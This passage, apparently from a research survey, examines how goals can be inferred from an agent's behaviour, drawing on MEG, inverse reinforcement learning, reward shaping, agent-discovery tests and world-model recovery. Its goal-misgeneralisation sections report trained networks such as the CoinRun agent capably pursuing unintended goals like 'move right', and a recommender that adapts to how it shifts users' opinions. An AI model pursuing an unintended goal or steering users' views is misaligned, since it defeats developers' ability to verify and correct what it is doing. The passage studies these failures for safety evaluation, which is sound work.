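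The gridworld probes decode the model's knowledge and its future moves, but not what it is trying to achieve. The decoded map shows a goal square because the prompt marks one with a G, and a model that wasn't trying to reach that square might well have the same map. An observer who judges a move by the decoded map has to assume that the model is trying to reach the goal. Luo and colleagues make the same assumption when they measure the value of a move by the remaining distance to the goal.

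*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) comes closer to reading goals. It describes a network trained on records of goal-directed behaviour in a gridworld. The records did not include the agent's subgoal at each moment, but linear probes could decode it from the network's activations.

A probe of this kind might explain the wrong moves towards the useless key. Researchers could train it on runs in which they told the model either to fetch a key or to go straight to the goal, then apply it to the runs with the useless key. If the activations during the detours resembled those of a model sent to fetch a key, that would suggest a temporary change of goal rather than a slip. But the probe could recognise only the goals included in its training.

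## How many different goals fit the same behaviour?

An observer who has no idea what an agent wants can't train a probe to find it, and has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does this, but more than one reward function always explains the agent's policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed this out when they introduced the IRL problem in 2000, according to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016).

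The simplest alternative is a constant reward. If an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, every policy is optimal, including the one the observer saw. Further observations can't exclude this explanation, because whatever the agent does next will also be optimal. MEG excludes it because a constant utility function always scores zero.

### One route, many rewards

Other alternatives are harder to exclude. Suppose a mouse lives in three rooms in a row: a nest, a tunnel and a larder. From the nest it can stay or enter the tunnel. From the tunnel it can go back or go on to the larder, where it eats the cheese and the run ends. The cheese is worth 10, and a reward loses 10% of its value for each step of delay (a discount factor of 0.9). The best policy is to go straight to the larder, and following it from the nest is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

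An observer who sees this policy can't tell whether the mouse mildly enjoys the tunnel or dreads it. Ng and Russell proved that a policy is optimal exactly when the agent couldn't gain by changing its action once, in any state, and then returning to the policy, so each possible change limits what the rewards can be. If being in the nest is worth 0, being in the tunnel can be worth anything from −9 to about 2.1. Below that range the mouse would do better to stay in the nest, and above it the mouse would do better to run in and out of the tunnel forever.

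### Reward shaping

Even more functions fit if the reward can depend on the move as well as the room. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit Ng and two colleagues with a formula from 1999 that changes a reward function without changing which policies are optimal:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

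Here γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ assigns a number to each state, which can be any number except in states where the run ends, where it must be 0. On each move, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The table shows how the mouse's reward changes if the tunnel has a potential of 10 or −10 and the other rooms have 0.

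| Move | Original reward | Tunnel potential 10 | Tunnel potential −10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in the nest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nest to tunnel | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Tunnel back to nest | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Tunnel to larder | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Direct route, discounted total | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The direct route is worth 9 under all three rewards, and a trip into the tunnel and back is worth 0, even though the rewards for individual moves differ. With a tunnel potential of 10, the mouse gets no reward for reaching the cheese and seems to be after the tunnel. With a potential of −10, it is penalised for entering the tunnel. What the mouse gains on entering a room cancels out what it loses on leaving, so only the potential of the starting room affects the total. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount.

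Shaping doesn't change the soft-optimal policies either, so MEG gives all three rewards the same score. Watching the mouse in these rooms for longer wouldn't provide evidence for one reward over another.

### Which differences stay undetectable

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which reward functions an observer can't tell apart in a fixed environment, even with unlimited data. If the agent is soft-optimal and the observer knows β, shaping is one of only two sources of ambiguity. The other arises when a move can have several outcomes, because different rewards for those outcomes can have the same average. Suppose pressing a lever gives a mouse cheese half the time. A reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for no cheese averages 5, but so does a reward of 0 for cheese and 10 for no cheese. The mouse presses the lever equally often in either case, although in the second its goal is to get no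 cheese.

An agent's mistakes can reveal more about its goal than perfect behaviour would, because an agent that always acts optimally shows only which actions are best. Suppose a mouse can choose cheese, oats or an empty hole. If it always chooses the cheese, an observer can't tell whether it prefers oats to nothing. But if a soft-optimal mouse chooses the cheese 70% of the time, the oats 20% and the empty hole 10%, the difference in value between cheese and oats must be ln(70/20) / ln(20/10) ≈ 1.8 times the difference between oats and nothing.

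The remaining ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal agent rank every policy in the same order. But the rewards can rank policies differently once something changes, such as the discount factor. If it rises to 0.99, a mouse with the original reward still goes to the larder, but one with a tunnel potential of −10 runs in and out of the tunnel forever, because each round trip now yields a small net reward. Even a tiny change can have this effect if the potential is large enough. At a discount factor of 0.91, for example, a potential of −200 is enough.

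### A goal and a way of choosing

These results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It treats behaviour as the joint product of a reward function R and a planner, a rule that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and irrationality. The observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

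At least three explanations fit a mouse that always gets the cheese:

- It is rational and wants the cheese, so it takes the best action by its own standards.
- It is anti-rational and hates the cheese, so it takes the worst action by its own standards.
- It is indifferent, and its planner sends it to the cheese whatever its reward function is.

Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner may ignore the reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

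Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem. Watching a rational mouse in a new maze might show whether it likes cheese or tunnels. But we can't distinguish a rational mouse that likes cheese from an anti-rational one that hates it this way, because reversing both the planner and the reward produces the same moves in every maze.

MEG has the same ambiguity. In the soft-optimal formula, β and the utility function appear only as a product, so reversing the signs of both leaves the forecast unchanged. MEG allows negative β, and therefore anti-rational planners, which is why a mouse that always gets the cheese scores the same as one that always avoids it. The signed version treats the avoider as having the opposite goal, but no observation of the mice's moves could confirm this assumption about how they choose.

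### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward. A short addition to that program can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent pair comes very close to this minimum because it consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. A planner that maximises immediate reward also comes close when it is paired with a reward for doing exactly what the policy does.

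For a person, the realistic pair is probably much longer, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what a person pays but not how much of the price is due to bias. Suppose the shortest program for someone's behaviour takes a million bits, the indifferent pair adds 50 bits, and the realistic pair adds 10,000. A simplicity prior then gives the realistic pair almost no probability compared with the indifferent one. Even if the realistic pair were the shortest, reversing both its planner and its reward would produce a pair only a few bits longer.

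Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the unrealistic pairs are close to the minimum length in any reasonable programming language. They argue, but don't prove, that the realistic pair is longer. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change their mind, so any division into goal and bias seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

This argument is persuasive when applied to people, but less so for simpler agents. The shortest way to write down a good maze solver's policy may well be "plan a route to the cheese". The realistic, indifferent and reversed pairs are then about equally short, so we can't choose between them by simplicity.

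### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the reward alone to be simple doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair can have a reward of zero everywhere. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the pairs described above, but not a mixture that ignores the reward in some situations and follows a made-up reward in the rest.

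Another reply is that people infer one another's preferences all the time and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them, and they hope that a few will be enough to infer the rest from data.

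That makes the result less bleak, because an observer may have good reasons for such an assumption. If natural selection or training has shaped an agent to succeed at something, it would be a strange coincidence if the agent hated success and also chose anti-rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that human biases can be explained as adaptations, partly because people's goals differ from what evolution selects for. This is a strong objection to attempts to infer the details of what people want, but it does little to make anti-rational agents plausible.

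Looking inside the agent can also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and think, based on her cards, that she will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. An observer who could see her decision procedure, and knew what its parts stood for, could tell whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. The two explanations differ in Alice's beliefs as well as her goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that different beliefs about the world can fit the same behaviour even when the goal is known.

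### Wrong assumptions about the agent

IRL has to assume something about the planner, so it matters how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. Skalse and Abate find that if the observer assumes perfect optimality, any error in that assumption can make the inferred reward wrong. Assuming soft-optimality is safer, because an observer who is wrong only about β will still rank all policies correctly. If the observer assumes a version of soft-optimality that values each action as if all later choices were optimal, they can still find the best policy as long as the agent takes the best action in each situation more often than any other.

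Systematic mistakes break this condition. Suppose a mouse wants cheese, but at one fork it turns right 90% of the time out of habit, although the cheese is on the left. An observer who assumes that mistakes are random will infer that the mouse wants something on the right.

A wrong assumption about the agent's patience also distorts the result. Suppose a mouse values cheese at 10 and a crumb at 4, and its discount factor is 0.5. Cheese two steps away is worth only 2.5 to the mouse now, so it takes an immediate crumb instead. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the cheese is worth at most 4 / 0.81 = 4.9, about half its true value to the mouse. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor, or in the observer's model of how actions change the state, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result, and it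 allows for rewards as contrived as the one with a tunnel potential of −200. However, much research suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate, although the standard models assume they do.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese 51% of the time is almost impossible to tell apart from one that goes 49% of the time, yet their inferred goals are opposites. Skalse and Abate show that every model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward has this problem, but their proof covers only rewards close to zero, for which the agent barely cares what happens. Either mouse has a MEG of about 0.0002 nats, so this kind of error is unlikely when the MEG is high.

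### Choosing the test environments

If the observer can assume that the agent is rational, changing the environment quickly reduces the number of goals that fit its behaviour. In the three rooms, an experimenter could close the larder. A mouse that still enters the tunnel must prefer it to the nest.

No experiment can detect a mere rescaling of the rewards, so Amin and Singh set that aside. For all other differences, they give a procedure for an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state with any probability:

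1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose which of each pair to be in. Drop the losers and repeat until only the best state is left.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

If a mouse is indifferent between oats and a gamble with a 60% chance of cheese and a 40% chance of an empty hole, oats are worth 0.6 on a scale where the empty hole is 0 and cheese is 1. Each experiment tests many states at once, because the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state. For 1,000 states, it takes about 10 experiments to find the best state, another 10 to find the worst, and seven more to determine all the other values to within 1%.

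Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. They then used 25 mazes, choosing each one to exclude as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. The largest error on any square fell to 0.27 on average, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random.

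These results assume that the agent has the same reward in every maze and that this reward depends only on the state. That excludes both of the shaped rewards in the table, because under them the reward for arriving in the nest depends on where the mouse came from. The results also assume that the agent is optimal in every maze. The procedure would not detect an anti-rational mouse, and the experimenter would infer the opposite of its actual values.

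### A recent system for inferring goals

Current methods still rely on such assumptions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to infer where simulated pedestrians are going, what they prefer and which places they believe are closed. The network receives ten of a pedestrian's other walks, five recent ones and the beginning of the current one. If someone often visits a place but hasn't been there recently, they may believe it is closed. The network predicts the destination from the inferred preferences and beliefs together with the current path. When an experimenter edits the inferred preferences, the predicted destinations shift towards places that suit the new preferences.

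The designers decided in advance most of what behaviour alone can't determine. Every pedestrian takes nearly the shortest path to a single destination, so there are no anti-rational walkers. The destination is always one of 24 known places in six categories. The network also learned from the simulator's records of each pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, which nobody has for real people. Doering and colleagues state these assumptions and don't claim that behaviour alone can identify goals. The network divides all its probability among the 24 places, so it would still predict one of them for a pedestrian who was out for exercise or trying to avoid someone.

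### Trusting a score when the goal is uncertain

An observer can trust a high MEG score without knowing exactly which goal the agent has. All the shaped versions of a reward predict the same behaviour in the same environment and get the same score, so the score is evidence for the whole family of rewards rather than for any one of them.

Different goals can also score equally well if the environment links them. Suppose a lamp always lights on the side where the cheese is. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats for cheese and 0.69 for the lamp, and more trials won't separate the two. If the lamp is on the cheese's side in only 90% of trials, the lamp's score falls to 0.37. The difference of 0.32 nats per trial gives odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of cheese after 14 trials. If the experimenter places the lamp at random, the lamp's score falls to zero. Always putting it on the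 side without cheese would be a mistake, because the mouse might then be avoiding the lamp.

A high score for one goal is much more convincing if the observer also reports scores for its closest rivals, measured in environments where the goals call for different behaviour. If an AI system scores far higher on its assigned goal than on any rival, its developers have good reason to believe that it is pursuing that goal in those environments. They still have to assume that the system isn't anti-rational and that its real goal is among those they tested.

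## Does a goal inferred in one setting predict behaviour in another?

An AI system can score perfectly on its assigned goal in every environment its developers test, then use the same abilities to pursue a different goal in a new environment. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

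### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The network learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still dealt with the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

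At least four goals fit the network's behaviour in training: getting the coin, reaching the end of the level, touching the wall, and moving right. All four led to the same reward, so more levels of the same kind could not have distinguished them. Tests with the coin moved ruled out the first goal. To test the others, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The network reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. Moving right is therefore the goal that best describes its behaviour, out of the four.

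Which goal a network learns can be fairly arbitrary. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. The training reward was equally consistent with a preference for lines and a preference for yellow things.

The CoinRun network got the coin somewhat more often than a player who couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, found a similar small advantage. It suggests that the network may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, and so passed the coin's location more often.

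More varied training helps. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the network went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But in a maze where the cheese was always near the top right corner, the network kept heading for the corner until Langosco and colleagues made the area where the cheese could appear quite large. It is hard to know in advance how much variation will be enough.

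### A wrong goal or a lost ability

When an agent fails in a new setting, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may no longer know what to do. Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices to tell these cases apart. They define goal misgeneralisation as behaviour that earns low reward but is still explained better by some goal than by a simple mechanism.

The definition was tested on four hand-written patterns of movement in a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives the penalty for each description in nats, where a lower penalty is better.

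| Movement | Device penalty | Agent penalty | Probability of being an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 20.8 | 5.7 | 99.99% |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 30 | 14.1 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random unless it comes across a memorised route | 69 | 72 | 7% |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 | 99.99% |

The agent earns little reward in both the second and third patterns, but it appears to pursue a goal only in the second. This matters for safety because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can do far more damage than an incompetent one. Langosco and colleagues warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that sensible prior weights for the possible goals are hard to choose.

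### Scores depend on where the agent has been

A high MEG score can also fall to zero when the setting changes. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 nats for the goal of getting cheese. The same mouse scores 0 if an experimenter puts the cheese on a random side each time.

The original inference fails by more than that fall suggests, because MEG is calculated with a new β for each setting. A better test is to apply the old forecast to the new setting. If the observer concluded from the first setting that the mouse goes towards the cheese 98% of the time, that forecast does 1.27 nats per trial worse than a uniform guess in the second setting. To test whether an inferred goal carries over, an observer should therefore fix both the utility function and β before looking at the new behaviour.

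MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can also get arbitrarily different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different places. For example, suppose a maze has two wings, each with ten forks, and one branch at every fork has a piece of cheese. Two mice would both take the branch with the cheese at every fork in the east wing and choose at random in the west wing, perhaps because a draught there blows the smell away. They differ only in which wing they enter, but the mouse that enters the east wing gets a much higher score.

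| | Enters the east wing | Enters the west wing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forks where the two policies agree | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Pieces of cheese found, on average | 10 | 5 |
| MEG (nats) | 6.93 | 0 |

With 100 forks in each wing, the scores would be 69.3 and 0. Each score correctly describes the evidence from the forks that the mouse reached. But a developer who tested an AI system in only one setting would have no warning of how it behaves in another.

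MacDermott and colleagues call this the primary drawback of MEG. They suggest also computing it in deliberately altered environments, since only a true goal, not a spurious one, should keep predicting behaviour after the change. They leave this to future work. Someone would still have to choose the alterations, and the CoinRun experiment worked because the researchers thought of moving the coin.

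### A known goal with unknown beliefs

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new setting, because the agent also acts on its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues show this even under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility, that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the original setting are exactly right, and that the observer knows how often each outcome followed each decision there.

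One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to cure as many patients as possible. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who also take another drug, which gives them all good blood pressure.

Suppose there are five equally common types of patient. The table shows which treatments cure each type now, and which would cure it after the second drug under two models of the world.

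| Patient type | Blood pressure now | Cured now by | Cured after the drug by (model 1) | Cured after the drug by (model 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |
| **Total cured by A** | | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Total cured by B** | | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

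The two models make the same predictions about everything that happens without the second drug, so the AI could believe either one and behave the same way. Once everyone takes the second drug, an AI that believes model 1 chooses B and one that believes model 2 chooses A. Watching the AI for longer in the original setting wouldn't show which it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues measure the uncertainty with the preference gap, which is how much better the AI expects one treatment to do than the other. Among the 40% of patients with good blood pressure, B is known to cure everyone and A to cure half. The other 60% could respond in any way. In the worst case for B, they all respond to A and none to B, so B cures 40% of all patients and A cures 80%, a gap of −0.4 for B. In the worst case for A, they all respond to B and none to A, so A cures 20% and B cures everyone, a gap of −0.8 for A. Since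 either treatment could turn out worse, the observer can't rule out either choice.

Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out. In simple problems like this one, the observer assumes the decision succeeds in every case the data don't cover and a rival fails in all of them. If the rival still does better, the AI will not take the first decision. Otherwise, some model of the world fits all the data and makes the first decision at least as good as the rival. If B still cured everyone with good blood pressure and A cured half of them, the observer could rule out A if more than two thirds of patients had good blood pressure to begin with.

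A doctor might reject some of these models. In model 1, for instance, improving the blood pressure of type 2 patients stops B from working. If the observer assumes that better blood pressure never makes a treatment fail, then B cures at least 60% of patients. But A could still cure 80%, so the gap could be as low as −0.2. Medical knowledge narrows the range here, but it isn't enough to choose between the treatments.

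Seeing the AI in several settings generally narrows the range of possible gaps. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, no amount of data from the original setting can rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a proxy for the intended goal, as the CoinRun network did. If the proxy correctly identifies at least 90% of cured patients, they can guarantee only that the gaps are no lower than −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing links the proxy to the intended goal, the gap could be anything.

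These are the worst cases among all models that fit the behaviour, and a real AI may have learned the sensible one. But they still limit what anyone can guarantee from behaviour alone. Probes that decode an agent's beliefs could in principle narrow the range further.

### Would the agent adapt?

An observer who can run experiments may learn more by changing the effects of an agent's actions than by watching it for longer. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this idea to define an agent in *Discovering Agents*, where they propose that something is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

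In one example, a mouse stands between two squares on ice. It ends up on the square it aims for 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it aims right, and 0.3 if it aims left. An experimenter can change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, and give it enough trials to notice. A mouse that wants cheese will start aiming left, while one with a habit of aiming right will keep aiming right.

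Further experiments show what the mouse values for its own sake. If the experimenter makes the cheese appear regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. A MEG score can't distinguish means from ends, since an agent can score equally high on both. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that labels each variable as a decision, a utility or neither. They prove that the labels are correct if, among other conditions, the agents always adapt optimally and the experimenter can change how any variable responds to the others.

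Under this definition, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to how actions affect the world, but the finished network generally doesn't. By this standard the CoinRun network is not an agent, even though Langosco and colleagues describe it as competently pursuing a goal. A language model that can read about such a change in its prompt and act accordingly seems to be an exception.

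Analysing the training process as well as the agent can reveal influence that is easy to miss. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender that maximises predicted clicks instead of actual ones, which is meant to remove its incentive to change users' opinions. If the click predictor learns from past users, a change in how content affects opinions would change the predictor and therefore the recommendations. The system thus adapts to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues count as a sign of goal-directed influence.

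MacDermott, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, later criticised this approach with colleagues. To use the algorithm, one must label each variable as either a mechanism, such as the chance of slipping, or an ordinary event, such as where the mouse lands on one trial. MacDermott and colleagues object that nothing defines the difference. The same causal model can be drawn either way, and the algorithm finds an agent in one drawing but not the other. They also object that the algorithm requires the utility to be a variable in the model, that it gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a degree, and that it is hard to apply in practice.

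The first objection seems too strong for repeated experiments. Kenton and colleagues suggest treating a change as a change of mechanism if it lasts over many trials, so the agent can learn about it, and as an ordinary event if it affects only one trial. The practical objection is harder to answer, because testing a trained network together with its training process means retraining it for every change. Training the CoinRun network took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. MEG is much easier to compute for a small task, but it doesn't test whether the agent would adapt.

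### Recovering an agent's model of the world

If an agent can pursue many different goals on request, its choices reveal a good deal about its beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can use the policy of any such agent to work out how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. The observer infers a model of the world from the agent's behaviour and goals, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) the observer has the model and infers the goal.

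The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot slips on 25% of its steps on ice, and an observer wants to find that number without touching the ice. The observer asks the robot to do either of two things:

- turn left, then slip on the next step
- turn right, then take four steps in a row without slipping

The chance of four clean steps is 0.75⁴, or 32%, so a competent robot turns right. If the second option requires five clean steps, the chance falls to 24% and the robot turns left. From these two choices alone, the observer can conclude that the chance of slipping is between 24.5% and 27.6%. Longer sequences give a more precise answer.

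This version of the bets comes from Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. Richens and colleagues use more complicated ones, about whether an outcome will occur more than a certain number of times. They prove that the error in the estimated probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P is the true probability, n is the largest number of subgoals in a goal the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate. A failure rate of 0.5 means that the agent is always at least half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent. For a true probability of 25% and goals with up to 101 subgoals, the estimate is within about 6 percentage points for a perfect agent and within 9 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. The agent therefore doesn't have to be very reliable, as long as it can handle long goals. It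 may still be badly wrong about rare events, because a small absolute error can be many times the true probability.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that when an agent's goals concern only the next step, even perfect behaviour places no useful limit on any of the probabilities. To choose well, the robot needs to know only which action is more likely to work, not how likely each one is to work.

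The original proof covers agents that never choose at random and can see the whole state of their environment. Cifuentes removes both conditions, provided the failure rate is below 0.5. Above that, an agent could meet the requirement by tossing a coin to choose between the two bets, so its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that the simpler bets are enough for agents that don't choose at random.

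The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that an observer can set goals in terms of states the agent can't see, so the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The proof also assumes that the agent is under no time pressure, since its best strategy after the first move is to wander at random until the required events happen.

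These results are consistent with the medical example because they assume that the environment stays the same. The recovered model predicts how an agent will pursue new goals in that environment, but not what it will do if the environment's rules change. An observer could find out which model the medical AI believes by offering it bets about the second drug's effects, but only if giving that drug were one of the AI's own actions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) covers changed environments, but its method needs more evidence. The method mixes two changes to the environment in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's best decision switches. This requires an agent that adapts well to many such changes.

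The bets would not have helped with CoinRun either. They work only if the agent pursues whatever goal the observer sets, and the CoinRun network did not take instructions as input. An observer of such a network has to infer its goal and beliefs together, from behaviour that may fit several combinations of the two.

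## Is goal-directedness in the agent or in the observer's description?

When several combinations of goal and belief fit an agent's behaviour, there may be no fact about which goal it has. Rajcic and Søgaard argue further that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the agent, so it depends on the model as well as the agent.

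MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who designed MEG, would accept part of this. Their *Agency from a causal perspective* defines goal-directedness as acting as if one were trying to steer the world in a particular direction, which makes no claim about what is inside the agent. The disagreement is about whether acting "as if" can be an objective fact.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections to the definition behind MEG is that it is too permissive. They argue that, without further qualification, any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. Their examples are a grid without cheese, a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and a stone that craves cheese but can't move.

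The formula gives zero in all three cases, so the complaint applies to the definition in words and not to the number.

Reporting the highest possible score as well would show whether the mouse had any chance to reveal a goal. A random mouse in the ordinary grid scores 0 out of 0.69 nats, while any mouse in the empty grid scores 0 out of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' measure, GD, might handle such cases better. For the stone, the random, actual and best returns are the same, so GD divides zero by zero and gives no result, which is arguably right because there is nothing to measure.

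The stone can score as goal-directed if the observer is wrong about its options. Suppose the observer assumes that it can stay put or move in any of four directions. The stone stays put every time, so a utility function that rewards staying there predicts all its "choices", and the stone scores ln 5, or 1.61 nats, per step. The formula can't reveal this mistake, so the observer first has to establish, as a matter of physical fact, whether the stone can move by itself.

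In the black hole example, Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict depends on how we model the situation. It does, and the observer can make this explicit by stating what the mouse may care about. If it may care only about whether the black hole swallows it, the score is zero. If it may also care which side it is on at the time, a mouse that always runs left scores 0.69. These scores are compatible because they measure goal-directedness with respect to different sets of possible goals.

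### This cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger

Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that goes after a piece of cheese wants that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. The general problem is to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an extra condition, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin.

A measure can distinguish two goals if they call for different behaviour in some situation the observer can set up. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese when it is hungry, but chooses a side at random when it has just eaten. The table gives the mouse's scores in nats per trial.

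| Trials | Goal: cheese | Goal: relief from hunger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always hungry | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Hungry in half the trials | 0.13 | 0.35 |

If the mouse is always hungry, no number of trials can distinguish the two goals. If the experimenter feeds it before half the trials, the odds in favour of hunger reach about 100 to 1 after 21 trials. Similarly, a tennis player who is far ahead can save energy if they only want to win, but not if they want to win by as much as possible.

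No set of experiments can test every refinement of a goal's description, however. The hungry mouse might want cheese in particular or just the protein in it, and either answer would raise further questions. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether gaining legal rights to the cheese would satisfy the goal of obtaining it. Nothing a mouse does could depend on the answer, so a measure that ignores the question probably misses no fact about the mouse. But an AI system that negotiates purchases could behave differently depending on whether its goal is to own something legally or to have physical possession of it, and a developer could test for this.

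People's attitudes are vague in the same way, but a goal can be real even if its details are vague. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says they left it at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. But they do believe it is at home, and we can predict that they will look for it there.

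Rajcic and Søgaard are right that precise definitions of goals become impractical outside toy examples. If a company tells an AI system to keep its customers happy, one could keep adding conditions to define that goal more precisely, with no obvious end.

### Two mice or one pair

In Rajcic and Søgaard's example of two mice competing for cheese, the calculation is much easier if the observer knows one mouse's policy and holds it fixed. They object that a model that leaves out mutual influence misses a crucial part of the reasoning. The objection applies only partly to a fixed policy, because a policy is a rule that can include responses to the other mouse's moves. But the calculation does leave out the possibility that a mouse might change its rule, for instance after noticing that its rival has been bluffing.

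This omission can hide a goal completely. Suppose there is cheese in two holes, and a weak mouse and a bully mouse each choose a hole at the same time. The weak mouse eats only if it avoids the bully's hole, and the bully wants to keep it hungry. If either mouse favoured one hole, the other could exploit that, so each does best by choosing at random. With the bully's policy held fixed, the weak mouse eats half the time whatever it does, so its MEG is zero. The bully's MEG is zero for the same reason, so two perfectly rational opponents score the same as two mice with no goals.

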